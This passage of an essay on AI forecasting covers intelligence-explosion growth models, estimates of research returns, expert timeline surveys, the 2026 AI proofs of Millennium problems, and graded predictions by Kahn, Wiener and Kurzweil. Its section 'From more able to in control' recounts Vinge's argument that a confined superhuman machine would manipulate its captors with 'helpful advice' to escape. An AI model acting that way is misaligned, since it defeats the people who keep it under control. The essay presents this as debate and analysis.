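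After one year the three cases differ by about 2%, and nobody can measure machine ability that precisely. Early growth is therefore almost no help in predicting whether an explosion is coming. Knowing that p is above 1 is not enough to predict when it would come, because the divergence is 1/((p − 1)k) years away, which is 10 years for p = 1.5 but 50 years for p = 1.1.

A real quantity of this kind does not have to become infinite, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on these models believes it will. His main objection is that if there is a minimum to what he calls the generation time, the time a machine needs to produce its improved successor, then only finitely many generations fit into ten years, and ability stays finite however much each generation adds. In the p = 1.5 example, each doubling would take about a month once ability had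 reached 1,200 times its starting level, and about a day at 1.1 million times. A developer that needs weeks to train a new model could not keep to that schedule.

Ord therefore expects any explosion to pass through phases. Growth would speed up while machines shortened the cycle, then settle into a fast but steady exponential, then flatten as ability approached some ceiling. That ceiling could be well below the limits of intelligence if, for example, training data ran out. In 1962 Good thought it "odds on" that no ceiling would keep machines below gifted humans.

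Ord also points out that growth depends on the scale used to measure ability. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the usual rating scale, but exponentially when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Squaring the scale for A changes a p of 1.5 to 1.25, but it does not move p from above 1 to below it. Whether growth diverges is therefore less sensitive to many changes of scale than the exact value of p is.

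### What research on returns says about p

Economists have a way to estimate which side of 1 p falls on. They start from a model by Charles Jones in which new ideas come from researchers:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, while β measures how much harder ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does on a given amount of computing, and suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of C computers. Research labour is then C·A, and substituting this into the equation gives p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is explosive if λ exceeds β, meaning the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, is above 1. A ratio of 1 means that each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles efficiency.

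Several groups have estimated the ratio from past progress by human researchers. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess, partly because it has unusually good data. Epoch AI's summary of their work, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, notes that frequent measurements over time are rare in software research. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used computer vision, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill covered vision and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares these estimates with a new one.

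| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

All but one of the ranges include 1. With k = 0.2 as before and λ at its maximum of 1, efficiency would diverge after about 11 years if returns were 1.89 and after about 76 years if they were 1.07, but it would never diverge if they were 0.83. The existing estimates therefore cannot show when an explosion would happen, or even whether one is possible. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the data are weak and the models misspecified, and that experiments would be the best way to make progress.

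Tadepalli's estimate is the simplest to follow. Each year, efficiency on a fixed set of tasks has grown about 2.5-fold (0.92 in natural logarithms) and research staff about 2.4-fold (0.86). The ratio of the two logarithmic rates is 1.07. The rates cover different periods, and published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

Tadepalli also objects to using a single A for everything. In the simple model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's early GPT models. Tadepalli separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and shows that both must improve fast enough. If capability lags, the tasks left to humans limit overall progress, and if efficiency lags, a fixed stock of computers has to cover more and more tasks. In simulations over the plausible values,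 capability passed its threshold in 85% of draws, efficiency in 56%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which could be the biggest obstacle to an intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if extra thinking cannot make up for missing experiments, a growing population of AI researchers soon has nothing useful to do. An explosion then requires each new idea to make later ideas so much easier that a constant number of human researchers would have set one off on their own. If thinking can replace experiments well enough, an explosion remains possible. Published estimates support both views. The model also omits machines with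 better research judgment than any human, which would make an explosion more likely.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers similarly judged the evidence inconclusive but thought developers should prepare for explosive growth. Good had claimed that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow the first ultraintelligent machine. The researchers cite a survey on a similar question, in which the median AI researcher gave only a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence.

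Progress can be very fast even if p is 1 or less. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse assumed strongly diminishing returns across the whole of technology, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, a ratio of only 0.31. They found that if the effective number of researchers grew fivefold a year for a decade, the level of technology would rise about 50-fold, equivalent to more than 300 years at the usual pace. Their formula takes the growth in researchers as an input, which could come from more chips, for instance. The value of p determines whether progress can keep accelerating when the supply of chips and people is fixed. AI companies already report that AI speeds up their research, but that is compatible with any positive feedback, including feedback that fades.

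### From more able to in control

Machines that far surpassed human ability would not automatically control what happens in the world. Turing inferred control from superior ability with little more argument than a "therefore". Good left the matter open with his proviso that the machine be docile. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be our tool than people are the tools of rabbits, but people, unlike rabbits, design the machines in question and choose what to connect them to.

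That difference underlies the best objection, which Vinge credits to the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler. Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were coming and would be a threat, but argued that people could confine them physically or build rules into them, then examine their results and use them safely. Good had imagined something similar in 1962, a single machine oracle under the control of the United Nations. Intelligence also has limits as a source of power. Ord notes that even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge and could still lose an unbalanced game.

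Vinge objected to both parts of Drexler's proposal, confinement and rules. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the captors, and over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely devise "helpful advice" that led to freedom. He also argued that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able, so competition would favour dangerous machines.

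In his story of the house, Vinge assumed that a machine would want to escape, as the prisoner does, but he gave no reason why it would. The argument from competition is stronger because it doesn't depend on machines wanting anything. A company whose machines must wait for human approval may lose to one whose machines act at once, and each company that removes the approval step leaves a few more decisions to machines.

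Butler had addressed a different objection, that machines depend on people to build, feed and repair them. He accepted this and thought it would make the machines treat us kindly. He then proposed destroying every machine, and added that anyone who called this impossible was admitting that our servitude had already begun. People could not give up wheat either, yet wheat does not govern them. His reply shows that people depend on machines, but machine control also requires that machines make the decisions.

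Vinge's competition argument supplies that part, but it rests on his claim, made without evidence, that safe rules greatly reduce a machine's ability. If the loss is small, or if rivals can agree to accept it, people could keep control of machines far more able than themselves.

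## AI researchers' own timetables, from Herbert Simon to today's surveys

Butler, Good and Vinge reasoned mostly from general principles. AI researchers can draw on their experience of what their programs can do and how hard it was to get that far. They have been publishing timetables since the 1950s.

### Four predictions for 1967

In the mid-1950s Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, and his colleague Allen Newell wrote one of the first AI programs, which proved simple theorems in logic. In 1957 they made four predictions, each to come true within ten years, at a meeting of American operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like factories and transport. Simon (1998) wrote in an email that the predictions had nothing to do with Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person.

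| Prediction | When it came true |
|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1997, thirty years late |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1996 on a loose reading, 2026 on a strict one |
| Critics accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | Disputed |
| Most theories in psychology are computer programs or statements about programs | Not yet |

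It is hard to say when the forecast of a theorem came true, because Simon and Newell did not define "important" or "discover". In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years. But people had already stated the conjecture, so the program did not discover it, and the result mattered mainly to specialists. Nobody doubts the importance of the theorems that AI proved in the autumn of 2026, 59 years after the deadline. On music, an audience at the University of Oregon in 1997 mistook a computer's imitation of Bach for real Bach, but the forecast called for acceptance by critics.

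Simon and Newell reasoned from a list of existing programs, which the blog Conversable Economist (2020) quotes. One computer designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several knew the rudiments of chess. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music that a competent judge had found aesthetically interesting. From these examples and the speed of research, Simon and Newell concluded that their four predictions would come true within ten years. They had no measure of how far a program that knows the rudiments of chess is from a champion, and closing that gap took forty years. They used the same method for all four predictions, but the outcomes range from thirty years late to not yet achieved, so progress in one skill was a poor guide to progress in the others.

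The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at the time that it was irresponsible to speak of machines that think, learn and create without carefully defining those words, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount in a chapter on Simon. His objection has little force against the chess prediction, which anyone could check without deciding whether the machine thought. It has more force against Simon's 1965 forecast, in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Machines still cannot do all human work in December 2026. When Simon published this much broader forecast, eight of the ten years he had allowed for a program to become chess champion had passed and no program was close, so he already had evidence that his timetables were too short.

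The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, had been similarly optimistic. They expected a small group to make a significant advance on at least one of the field's main problems in a single summer. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) studied that forecast and four other well-known ones and concluded that experts are generally overconfident.

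### Always twenty years away

Famous failed predictions may be an unfair sample, since they may be famous because they failed. To get a fairer one, two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a Californian group concerned with the risks of AI, searched the literature systematically and collected 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, found that 95 of these gave a timeline for machines with roughly human mental abilities. They reduced each timeline to a single date, the year by which the predictor seemed to think such a machine was as likely as not to exist.

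The most common prediction, whenever it was made, was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before they die. They also reported that experts contradicted each other, and that their predictions resembled both non-experts' predictions and earlier ones that had failed.

The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, reported in 2016 that it came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their public data did not record who was an expert. When AI Impacts sorted the predictors into groups, people working specifically on general AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, and most people outside the field expected it later still. These differences do not make the experts' dates more accurate.

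The cluster at 15 to 25 years is also weaker evidence about experts than it looks. Published predictions come mostly from people who think human-level AI is near, because someone who expects it in 150 years, or never, has little reason to write an article giving a date. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, therefore compared the individual predictions with all the surveys that AI Impacts could find. Donald Michie conducted one of these surveys among computer scientists in the early 1970s. It covered about ten times as many people as the known public predictions from before 1980, but Armstrong and Sotala had counted it as one prediction. Most of the scientists Michie asked correctly thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014.

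### Surveys, and two dates for the same thing

A survey avoids part of this problem because it also reaches researchers who would never publish a forecast. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked several groups of experts when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median estimate was an even chance by some year between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

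AI Impacts has run the largest series of these surveys, in four rounds. It invites researchers who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals, and it asks about a harder target. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labour" as the point when the same is true of every occupation. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts the machines.

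| Survey round | Researchers | Even chance: every task | Even chance: every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task. Occupations are made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be about the same or earlier. AI Impacts chose at random which researchers answered which question, so a difference between the groups cannot easily explain the gap.

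Part of the explanation is probably what people had in mind when they answered. Before asking about all occupations, AI Impacts asked about particular ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, and asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Researchers who have just thought of the hardest job will give later dates than those thinking about tasks in general. The format of the question also matters. Some researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10%, 50% or 90% chance, while others gave the chance for a fixed number of years ahead, and the second group's answers implied later dates.

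The two wordings produced closer answers about the near future. In 2023 the date for a 10% chance was 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. Researchers seem to have shared some idea of how soon automation could happen, but not of how long it would probably take. Few of them probably had a settled date in mind, since a small change of wording moved the answer by two generations.

The headline dates also depend on how AI Impacts combines the researchers' answers, which newspapers rarely mention. It fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. If half of the researchers were certain of 2030 and the other half of 2100, the average would stay at 50% for seventy years, and the headline could be any year in between, though nobody had named it. Tom Adamczewski re-analysed the 2023 data in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey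 forecasts of AI timelines?*, combining the two wordings and using the median of people's curves instead of the average. By his estimate, researchers gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also found that the press had reported the earlier date, for tasks, far more often than the later one.

Wording had a smaller effect on the answers about catastrophe. In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers four versions of a question about the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad. Its methods *FAQ* reports a median of 5% on three versions and 10% on the other. That difference is still large for anyone who multiplies the probability by the value of what is at stake, because it doubles the result.

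### The 2024 round

AI Impacts collected the answers for its latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (about 10%), of which 1,580 were usable. The gap between the forecasts under the two wordings had narrowed to 56 years. The survey team could not fully explain the gap but thought the different definitions and questions contributed to it.

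The date for tasks has come closer in every round. In 2016 researchers put an even chance 45 years away, and by the end of 2024 they put it 18 years away. The public predictions in the older database, by contrast, stayed about twenty years ahead as time passed. If a researcher thinks an event is equally likely every year and has an even chance of happening within 45 years, then after eight years without the event or any news about it, the even chance is still 45 years away. The date should therefore have moved eight years later, but it moved 19 years earlier. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, which suggests that AI had surprised the people who study it.

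### Mathematics in 2026

One question from the 2024 round has already been answered. AI Impacts asked when AI would solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million in 2000 for solving each of seven such problems, and mathematicians had solved one by 2024. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median answer in 2024 was about 2054. According to VentureBeat, the median answer a year earlier was 27 years away, or about 2050.

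In 2024 researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better than people by 2042, but did not expect AI to solve one of these famous mathematics problems until twelve years later. It is strange to expect machines to outdo mathematicians at everything for twelve years before solving such a problem. The two answers do not strictly contradict each other, since a machine could be better than every mathematician and still fail on a problem that has defeated them all. Researchers had also moved the mathematics date about four years later and the date for every task five years earlier.

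On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, that an internal system had solved one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about ninety years whether a smooth flow could break down. The system proved that it can. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In October the company released more than 700 further papers. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan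 Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

The event came less than two years after the survey and about 28 years before the median date. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most forecasters, had given a 7% chance of it happening by December 2027, for a Brier penalty of 0.86. As a rough comparison based on the survey's median, if the chance is the same each year and reaches 50% after thirty years, the chance within two years is about 4.5%. A single event at those odds could be bad luck, but a second Millennium problem within eleven weeks, and hundreds of lesser ones, make that a poor explanation.

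Todd gives two reasons for his error. He did not expect AI to master difficult problems with known answers so quickly, and he thought the gap between solving those and having a new idea might be larger. Both mistakes are about AI, the subject the survey's respondents were expected to know best.

Other causes lay outside their field. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at the Swiss university EPFL, told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone agreed Navier–Stokes would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Mathematicians had been closing in on it for years. AI researchers had no particular reason to know this, but it matters a great deal because the survey asked about any problem of this rank, so the date depends on the easiest one.

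Money also mattered. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one. In 2024, nobody could have predicted that race from knowing how language models work.

Mathematicians did not foresee all of it either. After OpenAI proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in October, Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford said he had never expected to see even that in his lifetime. Mathematicians and AI researchers each lacked some of the knowledge they needed to forecast such results.

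### What expertise in building AI adds

Knowing about AI seems to help with forecasts over short periods. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts underestimated progress but were more accurate than the public and the superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd counts Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, among the few people who predicted the mathematical results. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". One correct prediction is weak evidence of skill, because when enough people make bold forecasts, someone is bound to be right.

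Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, surveyed American adults and the staff of Anthropic, their own employer. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. More than half of the staff, and 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. These gaps may arise partly because people inside AI companies know more, since they see models before release, and partly because they chose to work there, many presumably because they expected rapid progress.

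Selection can also bias a survey the other way. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. But the team behind the 2024 round thought it had probably reached too few people from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it recruits from. If so, the survey missed many of the people best placed to see what was coming. The size of each bias is unknown, so readers cannot correct for them.

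There is also no reliable way to correct for the experts' errors. Simon and Newell's forecast for chess was 30 years too early, while the forecast for mathematics by the researchers of 2024 was 28 years too late. Someone who had concluded from the chess forecast that AI experts always promise too much would have predicted an even later date for mathematics than the survey did, and been further off.

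The experts also disagree widely with each other. The same review cites a 2025 panel in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AI would match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% said such AI already exists, 24% expected it within two years, and 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but researchers who look at the same systems and disagree about whether such AI already exists must be applying different criteria, so more technical knowledge would not remove the disagreement.

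The advance in mathematics does not necessarily mean that the date of 2042 for every task is also far too late. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding advocate of caution about AI, who said after Alpöge's announcement that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. The article also raises the opposite possibility, that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. A computer can check a proof and give the system immediate feedback, but no such check exists for a business plan or a nurse's judgment.

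The proof should still move the forecast date somewhat earlier, because machines that will soon do every task would have to be good at mathematics, while other machines might not be. The size of the change depends on how closely the skills are linked. Deep Blue's chess win in 1997 should hardly have moved the date, because Deep Blue could do nothing else. The models that prove theorems in 2026 also write software and do paid office work, so their skill at mathematics is better evidence of their other abilities than Deep Blue's skill at chess was.

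## Two graded lists of predictions: Kahn and Wiener's and Ray Kurzweil's

A survey collects many people's answers to a few questions. To judge one forecaster, it is more useful to have many of that person's predictions whose dates have all passed. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's list of a hundred innovations for the year 2000 and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 are two such collections, and both have been graded. Kurzweil gave himself 86% and a later grader gave him 7%, so a score can depend heavily on the grader.

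### The surprise-free future

Kahn worked on nuclear strategy at RAND before he co-founded the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, in 1961. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Wiener, a colleague at the institute, extended trends that they expected to last at least until 2000, among them economic growth, the accumulation of scientific knowledge and the recent growth of leisure. They called the result a surprise-free projection, and it left out wars, revolutions, depressions and new mass movements.

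They previewed the book in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of the journal *Daedalus*. There they described the projection as less surprising than any other specific possibility, but added that it would be very surprising if thirty-three years passed without many surprises. Both statements can be true, because the most likely of thousands of possible futures may still have a chance well below 1%.

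The projection did well on population. Continuing the growth rate of the time would have given a world population of 7.2 billion in 2000. Kahn and Wiener lowered this to 6.4 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. They did worse on politics, ranking the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia among the richer economies of 2000, none of which still existed by then. One of the surprises they ruled out was China growing at 10% a year, which is roughly what happened in the 1980s and 1990s.

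In a later outline of the same kind, the Hudson Institute advised readers to use its projection to explore trends and organise disagreements, rather than treat it as a prediction. That is reasonable, but a forecaster who gives this advice cannot also claim credit when the projection turns out right.

### A working year of 1,100 hours

The leisure forecast in *The Year 2000* was one of several variants. Veal (2009), in *The Elusive Leisure Society*, quotes the book's figures. In the mid-1960s an American who worked more or less full-time worked about 2,000 hours a year, and the post-war trend pointed to 1,700 to 1,900 hours by 2000. Kahn and Wiener thought people would probably start taking more of their productivity gains as free time, in which case hours might fall well below 1,500 and possibly below 1,000. One of their scenarios has a working year of 1,600 hours, and another, for a "leisure-oriented"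 society, has 1,100 hours spread over 147 days.

That is about seven and a half hours a day. With the four-day week described in *The Shape of Tomorrow*, Time's review of the book, it would leave about fifteen weeks a year free. Andrioni (2019), in *O futuro entre o lazer e a alienação*, adds that Kahn and Wiener expected only about half the workforce to work normal hours, while 20% to 30% of people would work occasionally to pay for their leisure. Like Keynes, Kahn worried about idleness. According to *Year 2000*, a New Zealand Press Association news report from August 1967, he said the amount of leisure available to Americans by 2000 could be "catastrophic".

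Kahn and Wiener thought the working year would probably be shorter than the range they got by extending the post-war trend, though Veal could find no reason they gave for this. Later American figures fall inside that range. Fortune's *The leisure revolution that never came* (2014) put the average working week at 34 hours, including part-time workers, or about 1,770 hours over 52 weeks. A full-time worker on the 38.5-hour week that Friedman reported for 2012, with four weeks off, would work about 1,850 hours.

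Veal suggests that slow productivity growth may explain the failure. Kahn and Wiener seem to have assumed that output per hour would grow by 3% a year, which Veal calculates would have raised output by 150% by 2000 if hours had stayed the same. The actual gain was about 85%. Cutting the working year from 2,000 hours to 1,100 reduces output by 45%. With the growth Kahn and Wiener assumed, Americans could have made that cut and still been 38% richer than in the 1960s. With the actual growth, they would have been only 2% richer. This helps explain why nobody chose the 1,100-hour year. It does not explain why people took so little of the gain as free time, since a smaller cut in hours would still have left them much better off.

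### Eight judges and a hundred innovations

The most famous part of the book is a list of a hundred technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely by 2000. It includes business computers, pocket telephones, human hibernation, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night. Some entries are very vague, such as "new techniques in adult education". In *Daedalus* they wrote that they had included the last fifty partly to show how easy it was to produce a list of a hundred. A reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* objected that they had not explained how they chose the items, and that without an explanation the list had no more than "amusement value".

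In the best-known grading, *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Richard Albright (2002) asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each prediction independently. Muehlhauser (2017) describes a five-point scale that ran from a remarkable prediction that had come true, through "not yet", to "What were they thinking?" About 45% of the predictions had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as accurate. Among the best rated were cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst were human hibernation, which appeared on the list twice, the use of nuclear explosives for jobs like mining, and cheap missile defence. The judges agreed most about specific predictions and least about vague ones.

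Albright sorted the predictions into nine groups and found that about 80% of those on computers and communication had come true, but no more than 50% in any other group. He attributed the difference to falling costs, which make innovation cheaper, so more people can learn and contribute, which keeps costs falling. The economist John Kay found the same contrast in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He argued that someone who projected the pace of change forward from 1966 would have expected far more progress in materials, transport and medicines than happened, and too little only in electronics. He also noted that automated grocery stores were technically possible by then but people did not want them.

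Kahn and Wiener were therefore mostly right about computers but wrong that the machines would bring more leisure. A forecast of working hours also needs an assumption about what people will do with computers, which can't be inferred from the falling price of computing.

### The price of confidence

Kahn and Wiener did not give each innovation a probability. They wrote that for every item one could find a responsible opinion arguing "a great likelihood" that it would happen before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of these estimates. If this means they gave each item a chance of about 92%, their Brier score (lower is better) was

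0.45 × (1 − 0.92)² + 0.55 × 0.92² ≈ 0.003 + 0.466 ≈ 0.47.

Nearly all of the penalty comes from the 55 predictions that failed. In computers and communication, where about 80% came true, the same confidence would have scored 0.17. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25 in either case.

Muehlhauser considers a milder reading, in which Kahn and Wiener agreed that 90% to 95% of the innovations had a "great likelihood", meaning perhaps 65% to 90%. He thinks the stronger reading is right, because they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations and described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. At the top of that range, odds of five to one mean a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the main hundred were more probable than that.

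| Probability they gave each innovation | Brier score if 45% came true |
|---|---|
| 92% | 0.47 |
| 83% | 0.39 |
| 65% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.25 |

"Give or take a factor of five" is too casual a phrase to set a threshold, and there are other reasons for doubt. Andrioni reports that Kahn and Wiener did not trust themselves to speculate about technology beyond the 1980s. In *Daedalus* they wrote that innovation would almost certainly occur in a hundred "areas", which is a weaker claim than that each item named would succeed completely. But if Albright's grades are fair, Kahn and Wiener were overconfident on all of these readings.

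We can't judge from the score whether Kahn and Wiener had any insight because, as Muehlhauser notes, nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were. Fred Iklé argued in the same issue of *Daedalus* that checking predictions cannot separate good ones from bad, because anyone can make trivial predictions that come true.

### Dates from exponential curves

Kurzweil bases his predictions almost entirely on the field where Kahn and Wiener did best. In Kurzweil (2010), *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he explains that he began collecting data on technology about thirty years earlier so that he could time his inventions to suit the world when they came out. He found that basic measures of information technology, such as the amount of computing a dollar buys, grew exponentially and very regularly. He calls this the law of accelerating returns.

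Kurzweil gets a date by extending one of these curves until it reaches the level that a product or ability requires. If a device needs a thousand times as much computing as people can now afford, and affordable computing doubles every year and a half, the device is ten doublings, or fifteen years, away. Misjudging the requirement by a factor of four moves the date by only three years. The date is much more sensitive to the assumption that the curve will continue. Kurzweil accepts that every technology eventually reaches a limit, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s. He argues that this creates pressure to find a replacement, and that transistors and then integrated circuits kept the overall curve going. He traces that curve back to the US census of 1890.

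Chess suited this method well because the strength of chess programs has risen fairly steadily on the players' rating scale, so by the 1980s there was a trend to extend. In a book he wrote in the mid-1980s, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would defeat the world champion by 1998, and one did so in 1997. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's earlier prediction of the same event was off by thirty years.

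Life expectancy was a poor fit for this kind of extrapolation. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people had gained a few days of life expectancy a year in the eighteenth century, a couple of weeks a year in the nineteenth, and almost half a year every year by then. He predicted that within ten years the gain would exceed one year per year, so that people's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking as they aged. The programmer and blogger Dan Luu checked the current rate and found that life expectancy was rising by about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and by only 0.1 in the groups that already lived longest. Much of the worldwide gain came from preventing early deaths, and each country has fewer of these left to prevent as it makes progress. Kurzweil's own figures from 2010, an increase from 37 to nearly 80 over two centuries, also average about 0.2 years per year.

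By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date for this change to 2029, according to Luu. In fifteen years the prediction had receded by eighteen.

Kurzweil expects the growth rate of computing's price-performance to rise, since engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, and in 2010 he reported that price-performance was still on his curve. Luu also disputes this forecast, replying that Kurzweil got the upward bend by fitting a curve to a run of silicon chips and one much older point. He adds that chip engineers already knew that shrinking transistors would soon stop delivering the usual gains in speed. The cost of computing has nonetheless kept falling, so the claim of steady exponential growth has held up much better than the claim that the growth rate rises.

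Kurzweil's best-known date is 2029, for machines with human-level intelligence, and he has kept to it since 1999. For a long time it looked very early beside AI Impacts' surveys, whose date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in 2016 and 2042 in 2024. But in the Cybernews poll, 46% of researchers thought that AI able to match a well-trained person already existed or was at most two years away. On that looser definition, 2029 is close to the middle of expert opinion, though it is still early on AI Impacts' definition. The date is three years away, and whether the prediction succeeds may depend on which definition the judges use.

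### How one forecaster gets 86% and 7%

In 2010 Kurzweil graded the 147 predictions for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", which together make 86%. He rated 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. Peter Diamandis, who founded the training organisation Singularity University with him, repeated the 86% as if it covered every prediction Kurzweil had made since the 1990s. Other graders have given him much lower marks.

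| Grader | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier count | 108 for 2009 | 94% correct or essentially correct |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% correct or essentially correct |
| Armstrong's volunteers | The 2009 predictions | About a third true, a third false |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 3% to 13% true, depending on how the grades are combined |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% correct |

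Stuart Armstrong, who also studied the database of AI predictions, recruited the volunteers through the online forum LessWrong. Readers who discussed his *Assessing Kurzweil*, including some of the graders, identified most of the reasons why the scores differ.

Part of the gap comes from which predictions people grade. Luu used the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited, rather than Kurzweil's 147. Encyclopedia editors presumably pick striking predictions, which fail more often. Kurzweil's own set includes the statements that China has emerged as a powerful economic player and that nanoengineering is not yet a practical technology. Some readers found the one about China obvious, but another replied that China could have stagnated as Japan did, and that its growth seems inevitable only in hindsight. Kurzweil complains that his critics are selective too, and cites one who listed five false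 predictions and only three accurate ones.

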